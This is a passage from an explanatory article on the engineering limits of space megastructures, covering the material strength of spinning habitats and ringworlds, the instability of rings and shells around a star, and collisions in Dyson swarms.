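Comparing habitats with planets by mass alone also makes habitats look better than they are, because a planet holds its air without walls and needs no spare parts. In one 1,000-person settlement that Turyshev modelled, replacing worn-out equipment and growing by 1 percent a year took about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident each year. Whoever supplied that equipment would have a good deal of power over the residents.

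### The limit on size

The strength of its floor limits how large a spinning habitat can be. Suppose a ring of radius R spins so that people on its inner face feel an acceleration g. A short piece of the ring that spans a small angle θ (in radians), with cross-section A and density ρ, has mass ρARθ, so keeping it on its circular path takes an inward force of ρARθg.

Only the neighbouring pieces can supply that force. Each pulls along the ring with a force σA, where σ is the tension per unit of area. Because the ring curves, the two pulls are not quite opposite, and their inward parts add up to σAθ. Setting the two forces equal gives

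σAθ = ρARθg

and therefore

σ / ρ = gR

The left side is the specific strength the material must have, which is stress divided by density. The cross-section has cancelled, so thickening the ring doesn't help, because its strength and weight increase in the same proportion. The product gR is also the square of the rim's speed.

The largest possible radius for a material is its specific strength divided by g, 9.81 metres per second squared. The engineer Tom McKendree's strength figures, reposted on a blog as *main advances* (2008), give 13.5 kilometres for aluminium, 16 for steel and 21 for titanium. Dyneema, a plastic fibre used in ropes, would reach about 320 kilometres by Janhunen's figures. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, has the highest measured specific strength, about 5.7 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram, which gives a radius of 5,800 kilometres. But that measurement comes from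 flawless flakes about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and nobody has made a cable nearly as strong for its weight.

These radii are for a bare ring that carries nothing and has no safety margin. A real floor also has to hold soil and resist the pressure of the air, which at sea level pushes as hard as a load of 10 tonnes per square metre. If x is the radius as a fraction of the material's limit, Turyshev's formula for the thickness of a shell can be rearranged to give

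mass of structure = load × x / (1 − x)

At half the limit, the structure weighs as much as its load. At nine-tenths of the limit it weighs nine times as much as its load, and at the limit its mass becomes infinite. O'Neill's own equation gives a limit of 13.5 kilometres for steel, although he wrote that there was "no sharp upper limit" on the size of a cylinder. His design, at 3.2 kilometres, was well below that.

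In *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024), Jensen caps the radius at 10 kilometres. In a companion paper, *Space Station Rotational Stability* (2024), he suggests that water-free glass made from asteroid rock could raise this limit to more than 25 kilometres. Jensen also found that beyond a radius of about 17 kilometres, a larger cylinder gains floor area but no more comfortable storeys. The air thins towards the axis, and about 1,600 metres above the rim its pressure falls to that of Denver, his minimum for comfort.

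### From cylinders to ringworlds

In *Open Air Space Habitats*, posted to a mailing list in 1997, Forrest Bishop pointed out that because air thins with height, a large enough spinning cylinder would hold its atmosphere against its inner surface and need no roof. This design, called a Bishop ring, is usually given a radius of 1,000 kilometres, a width of 500 kilometres and walls about 200 kilometres high at the edges. At the top of the walls, the air pressure would be less than a billionth of its value at the floor, so very little air would escape.

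McKendree's cylinder is O'Neill's design enlarged for diamondoid, a diamond-like material that engineers would have to assemble atom by atom. The usual radius is 460 kilometres and the length 4,600. The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined much larger rings, called Orbitals, which circle a star as a planet does instead of surrounding it. Each is tilted to the sunlight, as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Macrostructures* entry explains, so that half of the inner surface is in daylight and the spin itself brings day and night. A 24-hour day fixes the size:

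R = g × (86,400 s)² / 4π² = 1.85 million kilometres

The table applies σ/ρ = gR to all five designs at full Earth weight.

| Structure | Radius | Rim speed | Specific strength needed (J/kg) | Compared with graphene | Inner surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill cylinder | 3.2 km | 0.18 km/s | 3.1 × 10⁴ | 1/1,800 | 640 km², half of it window |
| McKendree cylinder | 460 km | 2.1 km/s | 4.5 × 10⁶ | 1/13 | 13 million km² |
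| Bishop ring | 1,000 km | 3.1 km/s | 9.8 × 10⁶ | 1/6 | 3.1 million km² |
| Banks Orbital | 1.85 million km | 135 km/s | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 320 times | 23 Earths per 1,000 km of width |
| Niven's ringworld | 150 million km | 1,200 km/s | 1.5 × 10¹² | 26,000 times | 3 million Earths |

Ordinary steel is strong enough for an O'Neill cylinder. No material that industry can make in bulk is strong enough for a McKendree cylinder or a Bishop ring, but carbon could be in principle. With a twofold safety margin, a Bishop ring of perfect graphene would need 6 or 7 tonnes of graphene per square metre to support its air and 1.5 metres of soil.

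Better chemistry is unlikely to close the gap between the Bishop ring and the Orbital. Specific strength is an energy per kilogram, and the energy of the bonds between atoms roughly determines how high it can be. Pulling graphene apart into separate atoms takes about 6 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram, which is close to its specific strength. Another substance might do somewhat better, but not the 320 times better that an Orbital would need.

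Niven had to invent a material for his ring, and Bishop called it "Unobtainium". A graphene ring of the same radius could only spin fast enough to give a 70-kilogram person a weight of less than 3 grams. The Sun's gravity hardly helps to hold the ring in, because at the Earth's distance it is only 0.0006 of the gravity at the Earth's surface. Spinning at 1,200 kilometres per second, Niven's ring would turn once every nine days, and each kilogram of its floor would carry as much energy as 175 tonnes of TNT. If the ring had the mass of Jupiter, bringing it up to that speed would take the Sun's whole output for about 115,000 years.

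### Ways round the limit

The simplest way to build a larger habitat is to accept weaker artificial gravity, since halving g doubles the maximum radius. This does not help a ringworld, and the health effects of weaker gravity are unknown.

Spokes could carry some of the hoop's load. A spoke can be thick at the hub and thin at the rim, whereas tapering a hoop would not help because the tension is the same all the way round. At twice the hoop's limiting radius, ideal spokes would weigh about four times as much as the load they carried. At ten times the limit they would weigh nearly 600 times as much, so tapered graphene spokes might allow a radius of 10,000 or 20,000 kilometres, but not much more.

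O'Neill had a better idea. He proposed that the cylinder spin inside a supporting structure that stayed still, with magnetic bearings between them. The outer structure would have to resist the push of the spinning floor but would have no spin-weight of its own. Its mass would then be

mass of structure = load × x

which has no point at which it becomes infinite. With stronger steel, he thought this would allow a radius of 16 kilometres.

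In this scheme, a static graphene ring for an Orbital would have to weigh 320 times as much as the air and soil it supported. For an Orbital 1,000 kilometres wide, the ring would have nearly two-thirds of the mass of the Moon, even with no safety margin. That is a preposterous amount of flawless graphene, but no physical law rules it out. The bearings would need a magnetic field of only about half a tesla, which a good permanent magnet can produce. They could never be allowed to fail, because the floor would be moving past the static ring at 135 kilometres per second, and every kilogram that touched the ring would release as much energy as two tonnes of TNT.

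The same trick fails for the ringworld, because the static ring would need 26,000 times the mass of the air and soil, or about a quarter of the mass of the Sun. A reader of Centauri Dreams suggested using the Sun's gravity instead. If 99.94 percent of the ring's mass stayed still, its pull towards the Sun would balance the outward push of the thin spinning part, and nothing would have to be especially strong. Another reader objected that the air alone weighs 10 tonnes per square metre. With air and soil, the static part would need 16 times the mass of Jupiter, or about 12 times that of all the planets together, which is an impossible amount of matter. The ring would also be liable to drift into the Sun, since *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (McInnes, 2025) notes that a uniform ring around a single star is unstable.

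The only way to remove the problem altogether is to keep the radius of spin small and add length. In his 1974 essay "Bigger than Worlds", Niven described the topopolis, a tube like a very long O'Neill cylinder that spins about its own axis and winds around the star. The strength it needs depends on the radius of the tube, not on the size of the loop. Bending a tube 6.4 kilometres wide into a circle the size of the Earth's orbit would stretch its outer side by only about two parts in a hundred million, which steel could easily withstand. One loop around the star would have 37 times the surface area of the Earth, including any windows, and matching the area of Niven's ringworld would take about 80,000 loops.

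## Would a solid ring or shell stay in place around its star?

A ringworld would need an impossibly strong floor, and even then nothing would keep it centred on its star. A solid shell has a milder version of the same problem. Mathematicians worked out much of this long before anyone proposed such structures, because they thought Saturn's rings might be solid.

### Maxwell's ring

In 1799 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that a uniform solid ring around a planet is balanced only when exactly centred. The slightest shift would grow until the ring struck the planet. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell took up the problem for a Cambridge prize in 1856. In *On the Stability of the Motion of Saturn's Rings*, he credited Laplace with the result, derived it again for a rotating ring, and asked what could make such a ring stable.

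If a solid ring centred on a star slips slightly to the right, the star's gravity pulls it further to the right. The slip brings the ring's left side nearer the star. Two narrow, opposite wedges of equal angle, with their points at the star, each cut an arc from the ring. The length of each arc is proportional to its distance d from the star, but the star's pull on each kilogram falls as 1/d², so the total pull on each arc varies as 1/d. The pull is therefore stronger on the nearer arc, which is on the left, and the star pulls that arc to the right.

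Adding up all the wedges gives the ring an acceleration of

a = GMx / 2R³

The acceleration grows in proportion to the shift, so the shift grows exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time of √(2R³/GM). For a ringworld at 1 AU this time is 82 days, so the shift doubles every 57 days. A ring left at rest one kilometre off centre would hit the Sun in a little over four years. Centring it to within a metre would delay the collision by only another year and a half.

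Spinning a solid ring doesn't make it stable against a sideways push. Laplace left the ring's rotation out of his calculation, as Whiting (2011) points out in *Sir John Herschel and the Stability of Saturn's Ring*, but a modern energy argument that includes it gives the same result. According to McInnes (2003), in *Non-Linear Dynamics of Ring World Systems*, the ring is stable against a push along its axis, because the star pulls every part of it back. At 1 AU it would bob up and down once a year.

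Laplace supposed that Saturn's rings survived because they were lopsided, and the astronomer John Herschel told the public in 1833 that a minute unevenness would be enough. Whiting shows that a small unevenness would not stabilise a ring. Maxwell found that a single weight fixed to the rim could, but it would have to be between 4.4 and 4.8 times as heavy as the ring itself. He rejected this as far too artificial for Saturn, and concluded that its rings must consist of unconnected particles, each on its own orbit. Adding such a weight would not stabilise Niven's ringworld, because Maxwell's solution works only if the ring turns at orbital speed, which is once a year at 1 AU, and Niven's turns 40 times faster.

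Niven added thrusters to the ring in his sequel, *The Ringworld Engineers* (1980). They are a reasonable solution if they act while the shift is small. Holding a ring of Jupiter's mass that had slipped one kilometre would take about as much thrust as a billion Saturn V rockets produce, and a thousand times more if it had slipped a thousand kilometres.

The thrusters would also have to cancel the pull of any planets. Wright estimated how long a structure could do this using its own mass as propellant. A structure with Jupiter's mass, with another Jupiter 1 AU away, would use itself up in about 200 years (his formula gives nearer 400), even if it spent the Sun's whole output on thrust. The lifetime rises with the fourth power of the planet's distance. With Jupiter where it is now, a ring at 1 AU would last roughly 100,000 years on the Sun's full output and about 1,000 years on one percent of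 it. These figures are rough, and the true force could be much smaller. If the builders had already used the planets as raw material, Wright thinks thrusters could keep the structure in place for as long as anybody might need.

### A ring that wobbles

Rippert (2014) claims in *Stable Orbits of Rigid, Rotating, Precessing, Massive Rings* that a solid ring can be stable around a single star without engines. The ring in this analysis wobbles like a spun coin settling on a table, so that its axis sweeps out a cone.

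For the same displacement, the star pulls a ring back along its axis twice as hard as it pushes the ring outwards within its plane. The plane has two perpendicular directions and the axis only one, so the pull and the push can cancel. If the ring wobbles so that its axis traces a cone, leaning 54.7 degrees from the cone's centre line, they average to zero in every direction over one wobble. The star also twists the tilted ring, and in Rippert's simulations this twist keeps the ring near the centre.

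He ran thousands of cases for 100 orbital periods and a few for 1,000. The ring stayed in place when it was tilted by about 46 to 63 degrees and turned at half to twice the orbital rate. It survived pushes of up to 1 percent of orbital speed, but not 10 percent.

The dynamics look sound for the perfectly rigid ring that Rippert assumed, but no real ring would be perfectly rigid. He calculated that the wobble would load the ring unevenly, with forces about ten times the star's gravity, and that a flexible ring would need an even outward force at least a hundred times that gravity to keep its shape. He proposed supplying this force with a second ring, spinning fast inside the first on magnetic bearings. But friction and flexing would gradually change the spin until the ring either lost its shape or left the stable range. He therefore expected a real ring to need active control, which would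 remove most of the advantage over Niven's thrusters.

Rippert also applied the idea to an inhabited ring. About 2 percent of the mass would spin fast enough to give people their full weight, and the rest would not spin. The floor would seem to tilt back and forth by about 5 percent. Even with the tension shared over both parts, his figures imply a material about 450 times as strong as perfect graphene.

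### Why a shell drifts

The wedge argument also explains why a shell behaves differently from a ring. In three dimensions the wedge becomes a narrow cone, and the patch it cuts from a spherical shell has an area proportional to d². This exactly offsets the weakening of gravity with distance, so the star pulls equally hard on the near patch and the far one. The pulls on each pair of patches cancel, wherever the star is inside the shell. A star therefore exerts no net pull on a uniform shell around it, a result known as Newton's shell theorem.

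A shell that is nudged keeps drifting at a constant speed and does not return to its original position, so Wright calls it neutrally stable. At one metre per second, a shell with a radius of 1 AU would take about 4,700 years to reach the star. This stability holds only for a perfectly uniform sphere. If one patch is heavier than the rest, the star pulls that patch harder as it comes closer, and the shell becomes unstable.

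Starlight would not push a displaced closed shell back to the centre, even though the side nearer the star receives more light per square metre. Wright's argument for this applies to a closed shell of any shape. A star shines equally in all directions, so its light has zero total momentum, and a shell that absorbs all of it gains none. Reflections inside the shell make no difference, because the reflected light only lands on another part of the shell. Two physicists, Osmanov and Berezhiani, argued in 2018 that light would re-centre the shell, but Wright found a mistake in their integral, and they accepted the correction.

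Wright notes that light leaving the shell can steer it. If the side farther from the star gave off more heat than the other, the recoil would push the shell back towards its centred position. The force would be small, but the shell would drift slowly enough to leave plenty of time for correction. A shell of Jupiter's mass that gave off all its heat from one half could stop a drift of one metre per second in about 140 years, after moving some 2 million kilometres, or 1.5 percent of its radius.

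A mirror hovering on only one side of a star would drag the star along, forming a stellar engine. In *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, McInnes (2026) found that a uniform disc hovering this way is always unstable, but a heavy ring holding a light mirror can be passively stable.

### Why a shell buckles

The star exerts no net pull on a shell, but it still pulls each part inwards. If the shell does not spin, its parts must resist this pull by pressing against each other, as the stones of a dome do.

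Cut the shell in half in the imagination. If its wall has thickness t and density ρ, the star's gravity presses inwards on each square metre with a force of ρtGM/R². On half the shell, this adds up to the same pressure acting on a flat disc of area πR². The other half holds it up along the cut edge, which has an area of 2πRt. The stress σ in the wall is therefore given by

σ / ρ = GM / 2R

The specific strength a shell needs doesn't depend on its thickness, as with a spinning hoop. At 1 AU, a shell needs 4.4 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram, about eight times the specific strength of graphene, while a ringworld needs 26,000 times. Graphene would be strong enough for a shell with a radius of 8 AU.

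But graphene's figure is for pulling, and the shell is in compression. Thin things under compression usually fail by bending, long before the material itself gives way. A plastic ruler pressed at both ends bows sideways, and an empty drinks can crumples. For a thin sphere, the pressure that causes this buckling is roughly E(t/R)², where E is the stiffness of the material. Wright set this equal to the pressure of the star's gravity and found that the shell survives only if

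E > GMρ / t

The required stiffness, E, does not depend on the shell's radius, so a larger shell is no safer. For a wall 10 metres thick with the density of water, E must be about 10¹³ gigapascals. That is about a billion times the stiffness of carbyne, a chain of carbon atoms that Wright gives as the strongest known material.

Making the wall thicker and less dense helps, but not enough. A wall 100 kilometres thick with a tenth of the density of water would still need to be some ten thousand times stiffer than any material with carbon bonds. It would also have 1.4 times the mass of the Sun, so its own gravity would crush it. Struts would buckle too. Dents and uneven patches would weaken a real shell further, because it would start to fold at its weakest point.

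In his 2025 paper, McInnes suggests an active shell, with sensors and motors throughout the wall to flatten each buckle as it starts. Engineers have already made small rubbery shells whose resistance to buckling they can adjust with magnets. McInnes points out that signals would travel at the speed of light, far faster than a deformation could spread. Sound in graphene moves at about 20 kilometres per second and would take more than 80 days to cover 1 AU, which light crosses in eight minutes. The control system would therefore have time to react, but the motors would still have to supply the missing stiffness, and McInnes does not estimate the force or power needed.

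A shell could instead be as thin as a statite, so that sunlight held it up and removed the compression. Wright puts the maximum mass at about 0.8 grams per square metre for a shell that absorbs the light. Such a thin shell would still drift, and it could not carry soil, air or people.

A static shell would in any case make a poor home. By the shell theorem, its own gravity is zero everywhere inside, so nothing would hold people or air against the inner face. The Sun's weak gravity would pull in anything loose, which would reach the Sun in about 65 days. Spinning the shell would give people weight near its equator but not at its poles, and the equator would need to be as strong as a ringworld.

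People could stand on the outside of the shell, where the star's gravity would hold them down. Around the Sun, though, they would have their Earth weight only if the shell's radius were 3.7 million kilometres, and sunlight would heat a shell that size to about 2,500 K. The arrangement would suit a star thousands of times dimmer than the Sun for its mass, such as an old white dwarf, the cooling remnant of a dead star.

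### Two bodies instead of one

Maxwell's result and the shell theorem concern a single star. In his 2025 paper, McInnes asked what happens when the structure surrounds one of two bodies orbiting each other.

If a shell encloses two bodies that orbit each other, neither exerts a net pull on it, so it can drift freely. A shell around only the larger body is always unstable. A shell around only the smaller body has no net pull from the body inside it, but it orbits the larger body as if all the shell's mass were at its centre. It therefore orbits at the same rate as the smaller body, and its stability depends on whether a small gap between their centres grows.

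Call the smaller body's share of the total mass μ, and suppose that the gap changes as e^(λt). Time is in units in which the pair turns through one radian. McInnes's equations for motion in the plane of the orbit then reduce to

λ⁴ + (1 + μ)λ² + μ(3 − 2μ) = 0

The gap stays small only if both solutions for λ² are real and negative, since λ is then imaginary and the shell merely oscillates. Both coefficients are positive, so this requires

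(1 + μ)² − 4μ(3 − 2μ) = (1 − μ)(1 − 9μ) > 0

and therefore μ < 1/9. The larger body must have more than eight times the mass of the smaller one. The shell's size makes no difference, as long as it surrounds only the smaller body. What keeps it in place is the Coriolis effect, which bends moving objects sideways in a rotating system and also holds the Trojan asteroids near two points on Jupiter's orbit.

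Pairs of stars this unequal exist, but they are not very useful for collecting energy, because the shell must surround the dimmer star. If the larger star is like the Sun, the smaller one can be no heavier than Proxima Centauri, the Sun's nearest neighbour, which gives off about one six-hundredth of the Sun's power. To surround a star like the Sun, the builders would need a partner of more than eight solar masses, which would burn for only a few tens of millions of years before exploding.

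The condition for a ring is much stricter. The smaller body must have less than 0.0044 of the total mass, and at that limit the ring's radius must be 0.464 of the distance between the two bodies. If the larger body is the Sun, the smaller one can have at most about 4.6 times the mass of Jupiter, which is far too little to shine as a star. A passively stable ring of this kind would therefore surround a planet or something like one.

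In McInnes's example, a uniform ring around Saturn would be stable if its radius were between 0.14 and 0.67 of the distance from Saturn to the Sun, or about 1.3 to 6.4 AU. A smaller ring would be so close to Saturn that Maxwell's instability would dominate, and a larger one would pass too near the Sun. Even the smallest stable ring would be more than a thousand times wider than Saturn's actual rings. The calculation also leaves out Jupiter, whose orbit would be crossed by any ring with a radius above about 4.4 AU.

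It also leaves out the pressure of light and treats the ring or shell as rigid and almost massless. The results hold only for small disturbances. A structure that is stable in this sense keeps swinging after a push instead of settling back, so repeated pushes could add up. McInnes followed his example of a stable ring for only about 16 orbits.

He also left out material strength, except in his remarks on active shells, and this omission matters most to anyone who wanted to build one. A ring spinning fast enough to give people weight would face the same tensile limit as any ringworld. A shell around Saturn would be much easier to support than one around the Sun, because Saturn has only 1/3,500 of the Sun's mass. By Wright's formula, though, a wall 10 metres thick would still need to be hundreds of thousands of times stiffer than carbyne.

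## Could a swarm of separate collectors avoid destroying itself?

Dyson avoided the problems of rings and shells by proposing a swarm of separate collectors. Each falls freely around the star on its own orbit, so no material has to bear the load of the whole structure, and there is no rigid structure to drift off centre. The difficulty is keeping the collectors from colliding.

### How the orbits fit together

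Two circular orbits of the same radius in different planes always cross at two opposite points, because both are great circles on a sphere centred on the star, like the equator and a circle through the poles. Collectors can safely follow one another round a single orbit, but however many there are, they shade only a thin strip of the sky as seen from the star. Covering the rest takes orbits at every tilt, including some that pass over the poles, and each needs its own radius to avoid crossing the others.

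Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, worked out what such a swarm would look like and how long it would last. He is an astronomer with Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search for alien technology. He calls each orbit, with its train of collectors, a belt. His design nests the belts so that their tilt changes gradually with distance from the star. Neighbouring belts would then move almost in parallel, so any collision between them would be gentle.

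Each belt has to clear its neighbours by at least the width of a collector, which limits how many fit. If the belts together need more depth than the swarm has, some must cross. Elliptical orbits fit no better, and randomly arranged orbits start crossing sooner. Lacki leaves open whether a cleverer pattern could pack more tightly.

A rough calculation shows how restrictive this is. A belt that forms an unbroken ribbon of width w at distance r blocks a fraction w/2r of the star's light. If the belts are spaced w apart, those between an inner distance r₁ and an outer distance r₂ block, between them,

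½ ln(r₂/r₁)

before any allowance for shadows. The size of the collectors has cancelled. Blocking all the light would take an outer edge 7.4 times as far out as the inner one, so a swarm that began at 1 AU would extend past Jupiter.

Collectors that avoid colliding can still shade one another, which reduces the light they catch. Wright's *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives the fraction of light caught by such a swarm as 1 − e^(−τ), where τ is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere they orbit on. Collectors with exactly enough area to cover the sphere would catch 63 percent of the light. Catching 90 percent takes 2.3 times that area, and 99 percent takes 4.6 times. If shadows also fell at random among the nested belts, the swarm from 1 to 7.4 AU would catch 63 percent, and a swarm would have to extend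 to 100 AU to catch 90 percent.

Thin sheets could nest far more closely than this if something kept each one facing the star. Otherwise the builders must let belts cross, and the collectors in one belt must pass through gaps in another. At 1 AU, collectors in two belts at right angles would meet at 42 kilometres per second. An uncorrected speed error of a hundredth of a millimetre per second would put a collector about a kilometre out of place after a year. Lacki concludes that a swarm with crossing belts would not last long unless every collector had its own engines and navigation.

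### If nobody steers

To see what happens when steering fails, suppose that N collectors, each of area A, move at random through a shell of radius R and depth d. There are N / 4πR²d of them per unit of volume. A collector moving at speed v sweeps through a volume Av each second, so the average time before it hits another is

t = 4πR²d / NAv

The covering fraction F is NA / 4πR², and the orbital period P is 2πR / v. Substituting both gives

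t = (P / 2πF) × (d / R)

Lacki describes the collision time as roughly the orbital period divided by the covering fraction. For a full swarm at 1 AU around a star like the Sun, with a shell as deep as its radius, the formula gives 0.16 years, or 58 days. For a swarm covering 1 percent of the sky, it gives about 16 years.

The first collisions start a collisional cascade, in which fragments from each collision cause more collisions. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned in 1978 that this could happen to satellites around the Earth, and it would be far more violent around the Sun. Lacki assumed that shattering a collector takes 100,000 joules per kilogram, about two and a half times the usual figure for satellites. At 30 kilometres per second, a fragment carries 4,400 times that much energy per kilogram, so a 230-gram piece could shatter a one-tonne satellite.

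He simulated the cascade with fragments spanning twenty powers of ten in mass. The first collisions produce mostly debris too fine to shatter a whole collector, but this debris gouges craters, and some of the pieces thrown out are large enough to shatter one. The destruction is therefore about 25 times faster than the first collisions alone would suggest. The original collectors and the largest pieces are gone in 0.0063 years, a little over two days, though grinding the remains to dust takes longer.

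The model does not track where objects are, gives them all the same collision speed and strength, and ignores the energy that collisions use up, so the two-day figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Stronger materials would delay the destruction somewhat, but Lacki estimates that no material held together by chemical bonds could survive an impact much above 11 kilometres per second, about a third of the orbital speed at 1 AU.

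A sparse swarm lasts much longer. Lacki's example is a set of 340 thin objects as wide as the Earth, just enough for an observer in any direction to see one pass in front of the star. Together they cover about one part in six million of the sky, and each would go about a million years before being hit. With 340 of them, the first collision would come within a few thousand years, and the cascade would then take about 40,000 years.

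The table gives Lacki's figures for swarms that would receive as much light as the Earth does. The sparse set has more members around larger stars because more are needed to be visible from every direction.

| Star | Distance | Time before a collector is hit (full swarm) | Time to destroy a full swarm | Time before an object is hit (sparse set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dwarf | 0.01 AU | 2 hours | 9 seconds | 7 weeks |
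| Red dwarf | 0.03 AU | 18 hours | 10 minutes | 41 years |
| Sun-like star | 1 AU | 58 days | 2 days | 1 million years |
| Star like Vega | 7 AU | 2 years | 80 days | 240 million years |
| Red giant | 14 AU | 8.5 years | 2 years | 20 billion years |

### Why tidy orbits do not settle the matter

Arranging collectors in belts, rather than scattering them at random, does not delay collisions once their orbits have begun to cross. Confining the collectors to a narrow range of tilts lowers their speeds relative to each other, but it also crowds them into a smaller volume by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Belts do make the collisions gentler. At 1 AU, belts whose tilts stay similar seriously damage each other only when their orbits have become about 1 percent out of round.

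Even gentle collisions are dangerous. Two collectors that bounce off each other leave on slightly different orbits, which thickens the belts a little. The belts then overlap more of their neighbours, including some at noticeably different tilts, so later collisions are faster. Lacki thinks this could randomise a whole swarm, and so destroy it, in a few tens of the collision times given by the formula. He suggests leaving wide empty gaps between groups of belts to stop the collisions spreading, or covering the collectors in hooks so that they stick together instead of bouncing. Both would reduce the light collected, since gaps take up room and clumped collectors shade each other.

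An abandoned swarm therefore survives only as long as its orbits stay apart, and the gravity of planets pushes them together. Over thousands of orbits, a planet's pull averages out to that of a ring of matter spread along its path. A circular orbit tilted by more than about 39 degrees to that ring slowly becomes elongated as its tilt falls, then changes back, in a cycle known as the Lidov–Kozai effect. In the textbook case, a circular orbit of radius 1 AU with an initial tilt of 60 degrees would stretch until it ran from 0.24 to 1.76 AU from the star, passing through most of the other belts.

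A planet like Jupiter would disrupt a swarm orbiting at 1 AU in about 150,000 years, and one like Saturn would take about 3 million. A companion star can act much faster, as Alpha Centauri B would disrupt a swarm at 1 AU around Alpha Centauri A in only about 9,000 years. The median time for stars with companions in the catalogue Lacki used was 2.9 million years.

Builders could keep every belt within 39 degrees of the planets' plane and still cover up to 63 percent of the star's sky. But a planet with a slightly elongated orbit makes the belts' orbits slightly elongated too. Jupiter would give a belt at 1 AU an elongation of about 1 percent, which is the level at which collisions become destructive and far more than enough to make closely packed belts overlap.

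A heavy swarm's own gravity also disturbs its orbits. By Lacki's formula, this would take roughly 3,000 years for Dyson's layer of habitats, which has the mass of Jupiter and sits at 2 AU. It would take billions of years for a swarm of the thinnest possible films. Passing stars have very little effect on anything close to its star, but nobody can remove them, and in a swarm with many millions of belts a tiny nudge is enough to cause collisions.

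Light also moves collectors. A rotating object, like the Earth, is hottest a little after noon, so it gives off more heat on one side than the other, and the recoil slowly changes its orbit. Astronomers have measured this Yarkovsky effect on asteroids. It varies from one object to the next, so collectors that start on the same orbit drift apart. For a thin metal plate at 1 AU, Lacki finds that this drift takes at least about 1.5 million years. Insulating materials could make it much faster, and heat pipes could nearly eliminate the effect.

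### Building for abandonment

A civilisation that wanted its swarm to survive after the civilisation itself had gone could remove the planets first. Lacki estimates that taking apart a planet like the Earth would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in a few days, and that throwing a Jupiter out of the system would use decades of the Sun's output. A companion star would take many millennia to eject, and would disrupt the swarm throughout that time. He also points out that if a civilisation cleared the planets from one star after another and its swarms failed anyway, no worlds would be left for life to begin again on.

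Choosing another star could be easier. Red dwarfs are more often single than heavier stars and have fewer giant planets. But a swarm warm enough for people would have to orbit a red dwarf so closely that, as the table shows, any failure would be complete within minutes. A colder swarm farther out would do better. Stars poor in heavy elements also have fewer giant planets, but they have less building material around them.

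The region between about 0.04 and 0.2 AU from the Sun has some appeal because the gradual rotation of orbits predicted by general relativity is fast enough there to suppress the Lidov–Kozai effect. But light also pushes harder at that distance, and collisions are faster. A sparse set of planet-sized objects would be safer farther out, and beyond 40 AU it would last about as long as the Solar System, even on random orbits.

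*Dust to Dust* (Lacki, June 2026) calls a Dyson swarm "not a good monument" because its prospects of survival are poor. The paper repeats the argument in shorter form and traces what happens to the debris. Around a star as bright as the Sun, light blows the fragments into interstellar space once they have shrunk to about a thousandth of a millimetre. Some of that dust could in principle settle on a world like the Moon and stay recognisable for billions of years. Around dim stars, the fragments keep colliding until they become gas.

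All this matters to astronomers hoping to find relics. It says much less about a swarm with its owners at home.

### What an attended swarm needs

A collector can keep its orbit in shape without propellant by reflecting some of its sunlight to one side. Lacki calculates that at 1 AU even a heavy collector, at a tonne per square metre, could change its speed this way by up to 140 metres per second every thousand years. Rounding out an orbit that has become 1 percent elongated takes about 300 metres per second, or some 2,000 years of pushing, while Jupiter takes tens of thousands of years to cause that much distortion. The correction has to be continual, because sunlight is too weak to bring an orbit back in time once it has gone through a large part of its cycle of distortion.

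Lacki also suggests that collectors passing close to each other could catch hold with tethers and fling each other onto better orbits. This seems difficult for collectors that mostly need to avoid each other.

Breakdowns are harder to deal with. Suppose a full swarm at 1 AU consists of 2.8 × 10¹⁷ collectors of one square kilometre each, on crossing orbits, and that working collectors always dodge dead ones, so that only dead ones collide. If one in a million is dead at any moment, each dead collector would drift for 160,000 years before hitting another. But the 280 billion dead collectors would together have nearly 900,000 collisions a year, and each collision would produce fragments that are much harder to track and dodge.

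The number of collisions is proportional to the square of the number of dead collectors. Limiting collisions to about one a year would mean keeping the share of dead collectors to one in a billion. If a collector fails on average once in a hundred years, a repair craft would have to reach each failed collector within three seconds.

That is impossible, so a swarm with caretakers would also have to be ordered. If the collectors orbited in well-separated belts, those that failed would mostly stay in their own belts, and the caretakers would have years, perhaps centuries, to collect them. Steering would then be routine upkeep, and the swarm's survival would not depend on it from hour to hour.

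The upkeep can never stop, though. Lacki considers self-repairing swarms, in which machines turn wreckage into new collectors and build their own replacements. Light pressure would still blow away the finest dust, and the swarm would occasionally need fresh material. He wonders whether, over millions of years, such machines might evolve to ignore the swarm and let it fall apart. A civilisation that could keep its machines working that long could keep almost anything working, so the swarm has no special advantage in durability.

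### Collectors that hover

A statite avoids the crossing of orbits because it has no orbit. Sunlight carries momentum, and a perfect mirror at distance r from a star of luminosity L feels a push of 2L / 4πr²c on each square metre, where c is the speed of light. The factor of 2 arises because the mirror sends the light back the way it came. The star's gravity pulls on the same square metre with a force of GMσ / r², where σ is now the mirror's mass per unit of area. Setting the two equal gives

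σ = L / 2πGMc

For the Sun this is 1.53 grams per square metre at any distance. Aluminium foil of that weight would be about 600 millionths of a millimetre thick. McInnes notes that aluminium still reflects well at 15 millionths of a millimetre, where it weighs 0.04 grams per square metre, so most of the allowance could go on struts, wiring and controls.

A complete bubble at 1 AU has an area of 2.81 × 10²³ square metres. At 1.53 grams per square metre, it would weigh 4.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a little under half the mass of Ceres. Dyson's habitable layer would weigh more than four million times as much. However, a closed bubble of perfect mirrors makes no sense, because the light would have no way out. A bubble that absorbs the light gets half the push, so it can weigh at most half as much, a little under a quarter of the mass of Ceres.

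If light pressure supported half of a collector's weight, the collector would still orbit at 71 percent of the normal speed, so its collisions would be nearly as destructive.

A hovering statite balances at every distance from its star, so nothing holds it at a particular height, and once nudged it keeps drifting. Close to the star the balance is unstable, because the light comes from a wide disc rather than a point and some of it arrives at a slant. Working controls could easily correct this by tilting the mirror. Without them, the Sun's slow brightening would be enough to break up the bubble. Lacki estimates that after about a thousand years abandoned statites would be moving outwards at roughly 14 metres per second, and that the Solar System would be clear of them within 100,000 years.

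### Bubbles that steady themselves

McInnes looked for arrangements that would return to their places without any controls. A very large uniform disc would not. If it moves closer to the star, light and gravity both act on its outer parts at a steeper slant, which weakens the push of light more than the pull of gravity, so the disc falls in. If it moves away, the push of light becomes stronger than gravity and the disc escapes.

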